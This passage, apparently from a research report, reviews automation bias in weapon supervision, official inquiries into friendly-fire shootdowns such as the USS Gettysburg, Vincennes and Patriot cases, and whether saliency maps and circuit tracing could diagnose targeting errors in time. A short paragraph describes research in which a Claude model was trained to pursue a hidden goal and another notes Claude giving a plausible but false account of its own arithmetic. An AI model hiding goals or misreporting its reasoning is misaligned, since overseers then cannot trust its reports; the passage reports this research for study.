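Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made everyday use of AI common. The cadets volunteered and earned a little course credit, and they may have cared more about getting a military task right.

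People did much worse in a simulation of drone strikes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) tested whether people would follow a robot's advice when deciding whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that participants briefly saw eight photos marked friend or foe and then had to decide quickly whether to strike each target. The robot's advice was random, but participants knew only that it could be wrong. Two-thirds of them let it influence their decisions.

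According to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, about 70% of participants' first choices were right, but only about 50% of their final ones were. They would have scored 50% by copying the AI's random advice every time. If a third of them had always ignored it, the average should have stayed near 57%, so the two published figures may not cover exactly the same decisions. The drop is large in either case. Carelessness is not a good explanation, because the researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and interviews suggested that they took the task seriously.

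### Rejecting correct advice

Supervisors can also trust a machine too little and reject its good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. At the air base, this would mean halting the guns while they fire at a real drone that the crew cannot see.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But the figures probably overstate how often people rejected correct advice. The civilians' figure is a share of 1,592 trials, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560), including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If those rounds were included, anyone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count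 as rejecting correct advice.

The same problem would make the 8% and 18% figures for following wrong advice too low, because some people had already given the wrong answer before the AI suggested it, so it could not mislead them. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

False alarms are a common reason people stop using automated warnings, and they are hard to avoid when real problems are rare. With the improved guns described earlier, an alarm that sounded whenever the second radar showed nothing would give about eight false alarms for every real one. The crew could easily start to ignore every alarm, even though an error is about eleven times as likely once the alarm sounds as it was before.

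### What training and workload change

Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment that tested several remedies at once. In it, 144 students flew the same simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

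Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who received it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those with the usual training. Telling students they had to check made no reliable difference, and neither did the word on the screen or a second person. The second person might have helped more if the experimenters had not also given each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to work on.

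None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of their training. This is a problem for supervised weapons, because a crew has to halt a wrong engagement without a prompt. Training people to doubt the machine's instructions may do little to help them notice an error when nothing alerts them to it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits Skitka's result if "prevent" means eliminate, since the best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a reduction from 64% to 43% would be valuable in a gun crew. Alberdi (2009) argues more moderately that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance.

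Making people responsible for the outcome does not seem to be enough. In Mosier and colleagues' tests, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes similar research on hiring, in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but giving them several separate ratings of a candidate instead of one overall score did.

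Reducing the supervisor's other duties looks more promising, given how well people detected failures when they had nothing else to do. But automation does not necessarily free up attention. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid found the work just as difficult as students without it, and were no better at keeping the aircraft on course. A commander who automates the guns and then gives the crew a second battery to watch could recreate the conditions in which people missed failures.

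### From students to a crew under attack

Studies of students and online participants may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly, on subjects in which they had no stake. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies that tested experts this way found much weaker evidence of it.

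Expertise doesn't remove the problem, as the pilots who shut down an engine showed. BrainFacts describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which means the AI misled the clinicians on nearly 2% of the scans.

A simulator lets researchers assign people at random to work with or without an aid, so they can be fairly sure that the aid caused any difference in performance. They can also stage many more failures than a working system would produce. Skitka's students saw 12 in about 67 minutes, and the advice on aircraft was wrong half the time. A gun crew might wait months for its first wrong engagement, and the results on constant reliability suggest that it would then be less alert than the students were. But a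 crew has trained for the job, and its members' own lives are at stake. Fear could make them more attentive or keep them from halting any engagement, and laboratory experiments on students can't show which.

Participants in the experiments on aircraft and drone strikes also had an advantage that a supervising crew does not have. They looked at the target and gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, so they could compare the two. When the guns at the air base turn south, the crew sees the machine's decision first and may never have looked at the trees.

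## Wrong engagements by automated air defences

Official inquiries have reconstructed several wrong engagements by air defences almost minute by minute. These defences followed written rules and a person usually decided to fire, so they are only loosely comparable to weapons that use machine learning. But the cases show what the crews saw and believed, and how long it took before anyone suspected a mistake.

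### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The USS Gettysburg is a US Navy cruiser equipped with Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles to defend ships against air attack. In December 2024 it was running air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles. Early on 22 December, local time, the Gettysburg fired at two of the Truman's F/A-18 fighters as they returned to the carrier. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but all four aviators survived.

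The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong. Press reports that quote the investigation at length also describe faulty equipment as a major factor.

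#### How friendly jets became unknown

A cruiser identifies friendly aircraft mainly through IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query, and Link 16, a data network through which friendly aircraft report their positions. Air Force Times reports that both had been failing for weeks, and that Link 16 went down for about three hours on the evening of the accident.

The IFF faults were intermittent, which made them harder to notice than a complete failure. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of faults, including out-of-date returns on the display and replies that the software failed to match with radar tracks shared between ships. The sailors on watch did not know the system was not working that night. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had just taken over, while the jets were returning.

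Other sensors were also impaired. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and that the radar of an early-warning aircraft overhead was malfunctioning. The same article states that no mechanical failures contributed to the event. That is hard to reconcile with the faults it describes, or with the more than $55 million the Navy has since spent correcting Aegis deficiencies.

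As a result, the returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The watch team itself mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing.

The watch team's expectations made this mistake much easier to make. The Gettysburg had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen. The watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or return. The Houthis also hit back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain told investigators this surprised him. By the time the jets headed home, people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

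A hypothetical calculation shows how the IFF fault and this belief combined. Suppose a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and a missile never answers a query. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly jets fail to answer, a silent track is 99% likely to be a missile. If the equipment is faulty and half of all friendly jets seem silent, the probability falls to 67%. But if the crew is already 95% sure that nothing friendly is flying, silence makes it 97% sure of a missile, even after it allows for the fault. Telling the new watch about the IFF fault would have helped, but it might have helped more to know that jets were still in the air.

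The captain decided to fire. The investigation called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that he had low situational awareness, which his team could not help him regain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigation also concluded that people across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent the engagement. That may be true of the group as a whole, but the information was scattered among people on different ships, and the captain needed all of it in one place.

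#### Almost five minutes without an order

The times below come from Air Force Times, which gives the time of the shooting in UTC.

| Time on 21 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The Truman launches its strikes on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning jets |
| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on what others had labelled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio calls, "Stop shooting at us" |
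| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain has still not ordered anyone to break off or cease fire |

The jet crews realised what was happening before the ships' crews did. The crew of the first jet, a tanker that had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone. Then the missile turned towards them. A source told Fox News that they ejected about three seconds before it hit.

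A jet that had just refuelled from the tanker was about a minute behind them. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile, which also turned towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and told his weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile passed close behind the jet and exploded in the water.

Saving the tanker would have required stopping the missile in flight. A cease-fire could have prevented the second launch, but only if it reached the cruiser's launchers within about a minute of the first shot. The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing on the second jet. In very little time, the lawyer's observation would have had to reach the admiral, he would have had to believe it, and his order would have had to get through to a ship whose crew thought it was under missile attack.

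TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it.

The cruiser made two wrong engagements, but could have made five in a halt time of just under five minutes if it had kept firing once a minute. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire on it. No published account attributes this to an order from the strike group.

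The quickest warning came from the people under attack, who shared a radio network with the ships. A farmer beside the air base has no way to radio a warning, and neither did the passengers in the next case.

#### Why the other missile missed

Accounts of the near miss differ. The Washington Times writes that the missile "deactivated before impact", without explaining who or what deactivated it. Days after the accident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) summarises an unofficial account that circulated among pilots. In that account, the Truman's captain heard about the shootdown from an officer who guides jets in to land, and the captain immediately told all ships to abort any missiles in flight.

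An abort is technically plausible. The common versions of this missile, the SM-2, home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so a crew can spoil an attack by switching off the beam. But the passages that Air Force Times and TWZ quote from the investigation describe only what the jet's crew saw. The missile's motor faded and burned out, and then the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. An F/A-18F is about 60 feet long, so this fits the 100 feet given in other reports.

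Burnout does not explain the miss either, because an SM-2 normally coasts for part of its flight, although a coasting missile has less energy to chase an accelerating jet. The captain's order may have come too late or been one of the calls that nobody on the cruiser heard. The best-supported account is that the missile missed for reasons the Navy has not made public. The cause matters because a deliberate abort would be a rare documented case of people stopping a wrong engagement after launch.

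### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is the official account.

The airliner took off about half an hour late, at 10:17 local time, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes detected it almost at once. A sailor who queried it saw a military code that he associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner was sending a civilian code. The military code most likely came from a different aircraft on the ground, because his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on. A check against a timetable of civilian flights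 also failed to identify the airliner.

The ship sent several radio warnings and got no answer. As the aircraft came closer, members of the crew reported that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. The ship's recordings later showed that the aircraft had been climbing steadily the whole time. At 10:24 the ship fired two missiles on the captain's orders, and they hit about 20 seconds later.

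The crew had seven minutes to find the mistake before firing and almost no time afterwards. Nobody with the power to stop the engagement seems to have been sure enough to do so. Even after the missiles hit, US officials first announced that the ship had shot down an F-14. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had watched the same aircraft and had not considered it a threat.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. That is fair with regard to the sensors, but the displays showed altitude as a number, with nothing to indicate whether it was rising or falling. A sailor had to remember each reading and compare it with the next during a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays in his comments on the report.

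### Patriot batteries in Iraq, March and April 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software sorts radar tracks by written rules. The crew can approve each shot or set the system to fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three men.

#### The Tornado

On 23 March a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew queried the track and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

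*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a Tornado coming down to land could meet them. The criteria covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's IFF transmitter had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

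The board of inquiry also thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the aircraft would have survived. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have led to the loss of the radar and the crew's deaths. The crew had no particular reason to doubt the symbol, and its training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

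Within days, the warning receiver in a US F-16 indicated that a radar was targeting the jet, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

#### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer ordered them to "ready" so that they could fire if needed, but the system was in automatic mode and fired two missiles on its own once the launchers were ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

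Of all the cases here, this comes closest to an autonomous weapon going wrong, since no person chose the target or gave the order to fire. The people involved could have stopped the engagement until the launchers became ready, but they thought they would still have one decision left after that.

The Defense Science Board, a US advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. In about a month of fighting, Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties. When friendly sorties so far outnumber attacks, even a very rare error can produce a large share of the alarms. Suppose the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and recognised all nine real attacks. About four of the 13 or so missiles it displayed, or 31%, would be friendly aircraft. The panel found that the system operated largely automatically and that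 crews had learned to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### Kuwait in 2026 and Lohatlha in 2007

Three US F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026 (US Eastern time), in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident. TWZ concluded from video of the damage that another aircraft had hit the jets from behind with fairly small missiles. The evidence points to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, so this was probably not a repeat of 2003, when air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. If the F/A-18 used heat-seeking missiles, the American pilots may not have known anyone was shooting at them until the missiles exploded.

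This explanation is provisional because it rests on video, which is weaker evidence than an investigators' report. The video does not show what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or believed, or whether anyone tried to call him off. The case so far provides little evidence about automated weapons, because the pilot apparently made the same mistake three times in a row without one.

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite an accident at the South African army's training ground at Lohatlha on 12 October 2007. During a firing exercise, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired into the soldiers beside it, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. Early press reports suggested that a computer had taken control of the gun, and the story spread that a robot cannon had killed the soldiers.

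The official inquiry pointed to a small spring pin that had sheared in the mechanism that turns the gun. The gun swung left while it was firing and fired 15 to 20 rounds at neighbouring guns, which takes about one second at its normal rate of about 18 rounds a second. The soldiers could see at once that something was wrong, but nobody could have reached a switch in time.

The cause at Lohatlha was a piece of metal. The gun had not selected a target, so this was not a targeting mistake by software. The case is still a useful warning about diagnosing such failures, because witnesses saw a computerised gun behave as if it had chosen to attack its own side.

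### Whether to blame the training or the software

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, puts much of the blame for the 2003 shootdowns on unwarranted trust in automation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army treated automation as a reason to ask less of its crews, when supervising an automated system takes more expertise. Crews practised standard drills until they could do them quickly, but got much less practice at judging whether the label on the screen made sense. One general asked Hawley how to keep soldiers alert through almost 24 hours of boredom and ready for one minute of panic. Experiments on automation bias and vigilance suggest that this is very hard for anyone.

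Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that accidents like those of the Vincennes and the Patriots have roots in how militaries buy and develop software. Developers traditionally settled the requirements at the start, wrote the software over several years and then handed it over. Operators had little chance to point out a confusing display or an unrealistic rule while it was still easy to change. By the time a crew encountered the problem, the only remedy left was to train people to work around it.

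The two explanations overlap. Hawley also criticises designers for automating whatever they could without thinking about the job this left for people. He reports that tests before the war had revealed the Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that neither the software nor the training took proper account of it. Ding would probably agree that a better-trained crew might have caught some of the errors. Hawley and Ding differ mainly over where to start reducing accidents.

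The Tornado case supports both. The Patriot crew believed a wrong label, as Hawley's account would predict, and the label was wrong because someone had written criteria too broad for that war.

Ding's explanation fits the Vincennes shootdown better than excessive trust in the machine does, because the display made it hard to see that the airliner was climbing. Excessive trust is a poor explanation because the system recorded the climb correctly, and the crew would have done better to believe it.

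The Gettysburg is the most informative case for comparing Hawley and Ding. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators found the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Air Force Times reports a false belief that Link 16 and the IFF were working. Both findings support Hawley. But a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet, which supports Ding.

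More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. The software fault therefore led to a shootdown only in combination with a new watch, a crew that had hardly worked with the carrier, and jets returning in the middle of an attack. Other ships may have been luckier, since few of them can have faced all of these at once. But if the IFF and Link 16 had been working, the jets would probably have shown up as friendly, and poor training would have mattered much less that night.

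The Navy has acted on both explanations. It paid for the software corrections and started 15 training initiatives. This seems sensible, but if accidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible. The software fix seems the better of the two because it reaches every ship and still works when the crew changes, but it can only correct a fault that someone has found.

### What carries over to learned systems

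Much of what went wrong on the Gettysburg could happen whatever software picks a weapon's targets. The new watch did not know about the broken IFF, and the crew was not listening when the cease-fire call came. A learned classifier would not have fixed either problem. A crew supervising a learned system could lose minutes in the same way, although it might be better drilled. In the F/A-18 shootdown in Iraq, the officer misunderstood which mode the Patriot was in, a mistake people can make with any automated weapon. How the system classified tracks once the launchers were ready played no part.

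A learned classifier might have prevented some of these deaths. An airliner climbing along a civilian route and a fighter approaching a carrier move in characteristic ways, and a model trained on many such tracks might have recognised them without IFF. But it might also have confidently labelled a contact "cruise missile" when the evidence supported only "unknown". The Gettysburg's screens at least left the contact's identity undecided, although the watch team then decided it too quickly.

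The bigger difference is in how well engineers can find and fix the cause after an accident. Investigators traced the Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado to overly broad criteria, the false F-14 identification on the Vincennes to a query aimed at the wrong place, and the gun malfunction at Lohatlha to a sheared pin. From each finding, engineers could work out what to change and where else to look for the same problem. For example, they could narrow the Patriot's criteria and then check, line by line, which real missiles the new version would miss.

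Suppose instead that a learned classifier had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. Engineers could add landing Tornados to the training set and confirm that the new model classified them correctly. But they might never find out which feature of the track had caused the old model's error, so they could not be sure whether a different jet on a slightly different approach would cause the same error. They would have to test many such approaches, and in the meantime the battery's crew would have to decide how far to trust the classifier's labels.

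## Whether explanations can supply the diagnosis in time

When a learned classifier mislabels a landing jet, engineers want to know which feature of the track caused the error, and a crew wants to know something similar while the guns are still firing. Researchers call the many methods for finding this out explainable AI, or interpretability when the methods examine a network's inner workings. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what the model did with a particular input. Even a faithful explanation is of little use to a crew if it arrives too late or looks the same for right and wrong engagements.

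### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to the label, usually as bright patches laid over the picture. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values and $S$ is the raw score for a class such as "attack drone". For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3.

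The gradient covers only tiny changes. A score may have levelled off, so that slightly brightening the turret of a tank changes nothing, even though painting the turret out would change a lot. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image $b$, fading in the real one over $m$ small steps and averaging each pixel's gradient $g_i$ along the way. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the real pixel and the blank one:

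$$A_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

Another popular method, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. That layer has a coarse grid, so the map is made up of blurry patches.

### A highlighted outline

Even when the network is wrong, the map can highlight the outline of a vehicle, which looks reassuring because it suggests that the network used the vehicle and not the ground around it.

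Take a very simple classifier that looks for two features, a boxy outline and a gun barrel, and gives each a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$S = 5 \times \text{outline} + 2 \times \text{barrel}$$

The model adds 5 points for a boxy outline and 2 for a barrel, and labels anything that scores 4 or more a tank. A tank has both features and scores 7. A combine harvester has a boxy outline but no barrel, so it scores 5 and the model labels it a tank too. The gradient equals the model's weights in both cases, so the two explanations are identical, and both are perfectly faithful to the model.

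Multiplying the gradient by the input helps a little. The tank gets 5 and 2 and the harvester gets 5 and 0, so a careful observer might notice that the map highlights nothing where the barrel should be. But a tank with its barrel behind a tree also gets 5 and 0. The crew therefore has to know whether there is a barrel in order to interpret the map, and they would hardly need the map if they could see that for themselves.

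Real networks produce the same ambiguity. Wood describes an example from Rudin (2019) with two maps of one photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks remarkably similar to the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested explanation methods on AI models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, the best method scored 0.603 on a faithfulness test when the model's answer was right and 0.591 when it was wrong. An explanation method should work equally well on right and wrong answers, so a faithful map is no evidence that the label is correct.

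In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 surprising engagements were wrong. If the map highlights the target's outline in 90% of correct engagements and 85% of wrong ones, seeing a highlighted outline lowers the probability of error from 10% to 9.5%.

A map that highlights the ground would be more worrying, because it could expose a learned shortcut, but it is still weak evidence about a single engagement. Shaya's radar networks could often identify a vehicle correctly from the background alone, so a highlighted background will accompany many right answers too. Such maps are much more useful to an engineer, who can look at a thousand of them and see that the network keeps using the ground.

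### How researchers test faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether popular saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

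Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM both failed. Both methods' maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. Such a method may highlight a vehicle's outline merely because it is an edge.

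After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many of the model's layers, the integrated gradients map still showed a recognisable bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

These tests can rule out a method, but one that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, which are closer to what a weapon's camera would use.

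Newer studies mostly measure faithfulness by changing the image. In a *deletion* test, software removes the brightest regions of the map first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. An *insertion* test starts with an empty image and restores those regions first. The result can depend heavily on how the software removes regions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven methods on a network that classifies breast scans. When regions were painted over with an extreme dark value, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for removing regions at random (lower is better). When regions were removed from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512.

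The maps were the same in both tests. The results probably differed because a painted-over scan is unfamiliar input, so the network's confidence drops wherever the paint goes. Poolpol and colleagues studied one network, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly, but painting over regions causes the same problem for any image classifier.

Different tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of these are *sufficiency*, which is how much the model's confidence falls when it sees only the highlighted part of the input, and *comprehensiveness*, which is how much it falls without that part. A good explanation should produce a small drop on the first and a large drop on the second.

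Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that an object is a tank, and two methods highlight different parts of it.

| Highlighted part | Confidence with only this part | Confidence without this part | Sufficiency drop | Comprehensiveness drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun barrel | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Hull | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The barrel is the better explanation by sufficiency and the hull by comprehensiveness. Both measures are reasonable, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that people have to justify choosing one by what they need the explanation for. A crew that wants to know whether the gun would have fired without the bright patch in the trees needs the comprehensiveness measure.

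If two explanation maps on a console highlight different things, the crew cannot infer that the weapon is malfunctioning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which methods that people treat as interchangeable often ranked features quite differently, with median rank correlations below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they compute different quantities. In addition, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method of this type can have all of a short list of intuitive properties.

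Developers can still improve attribution maps. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) combined gradients with the effects of altering regions of the image. This made the maps more faithful, as measured by the deletion test, but took more computation. The paper's benchmark also revealed a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that is not visible in the maps themselves.

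### Counterfactuals, examples and concepts

A *counterfactual* explanation is a small change to the input that would have produced a different label. If $f(x)$ is the label for image $x$, the software looks for

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - x \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

A counterfactual explanation method adjusts the image repeatedly until the label changes. The crew might learn that the classifier would have labelled the object a crop-sprayer if one bright spot had been missing. Anyone can verify this by running the altered image through the model.

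The smallest change that flips a label may mean nothing to a person, because changes that people hardly notice can be enough. Developers can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as removing a whole part, but then the explanation depends on which changes they allowed. An easily flipped label suggests that the classifier was near a borderline, but the crew can't tell from that which label is correct.

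*Example-based* methods retrieve the training images that most resemble the current one, usually by comparing the activity they produce inside the network. If the network labels an object an "attack drone" but the closest matches look nothing like the object on the camera feed, the input may be unfamiliar. But if the network recognises tanks by the sand around them, these methods will retrieve other sandy scenes, which may look convincing. To test whether particular examples influenced the label, engineers would have to retrain the model without them.

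*Concept* methods start from something people can name, such as a propeller. Engineers collect images with and without propellers and find the direction $v$ in the network's internal activity $h$ that best separates the two groups. They then calculate how strongly the score rises in that direction:

$$C = \nabla_h S \cdot v$$

A positive result means that more "propeller" would raise the score. According to *ConEx* (2026), one such method, Visual-TCAV, maps one concept at a time, chosen by the user. The crew would have to know which concept to choose, and engineers would have to have prepared it beforehand. The engineers would probably prepare "propeller" but might not think of "texture of the ground".

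*ConEx* uses parts of an object as concepts. It tests its maps partly on FunnyBirds, a set of 500 bird images in 50 classes. Researchers can change each bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail and measure how much each part really matters. Changing the parts avoids the unnatural images that deletion tests create. Developers could build a similar test for vehicles or drones, although a good result on artificial vehicles might not carry over to real ones covered in mud.

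### Tracing circuits inside a network

Circuit tracing is an attempt to follow the intermediate steps of a network's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Because a single unit in such a network often does several unrelated jobs, they trained a replacement model to approximate the original's internal activity using 30 million *features*, many of which stand for something a person can name.

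For a given prompt, the software draws a graph of which features influenced which others. People then label and group the features and interpret the graph. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". To check this, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers changed one proposed step and got the result their explanation predicted.

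Other findings bear more directly on diagnosing a weapon. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit that makes Claude decline a question unless a feature for "known" names suppresses it. When Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the feature can suppress the circuit anyway, and Claude makes up an answer. If a targeting model had a comparable mechanism, tracing might identify unfamiliar input as the cause of an error. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and interpretability methods found features related to that goal. This suggests these methods might also help engineers detect a badly specified goal.

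A model's written explanation of its own output is no substitute for tracing its computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1, but the tracing showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. If a language model in a weapon's console wrote, "I fired because I detected a rotor", that explanation could also be plausible but wrong.

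Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic also reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. These figures date from March 2025, and Anthropic thought AI assistance might speed up the work, but the time would have to fall from a few hours to a few seconds to help stop a wrong engagement.

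Nearly all of this research concerns language models. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method, demonstrates it on an 18-layer language model. Anthropic released tools for language models in May 2025, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues carried out replications on language models across five organisations. Targeting classifiers are usually much smaller, which should help, but a feature in a radar image may be harder to name than "Texas". How well the method would work there is an open question.

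### What fits into the halt time

The times below are rough estimates for one camera image on a modern graphics processor, except the hours for circuit tracing, which come from Anthropic's work on language models.

| Method | Time to run | Time for a person to read | What it might help to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Well under a second for a plain gradient | A few seconds | The position of a hidden target, or reliance on the background |
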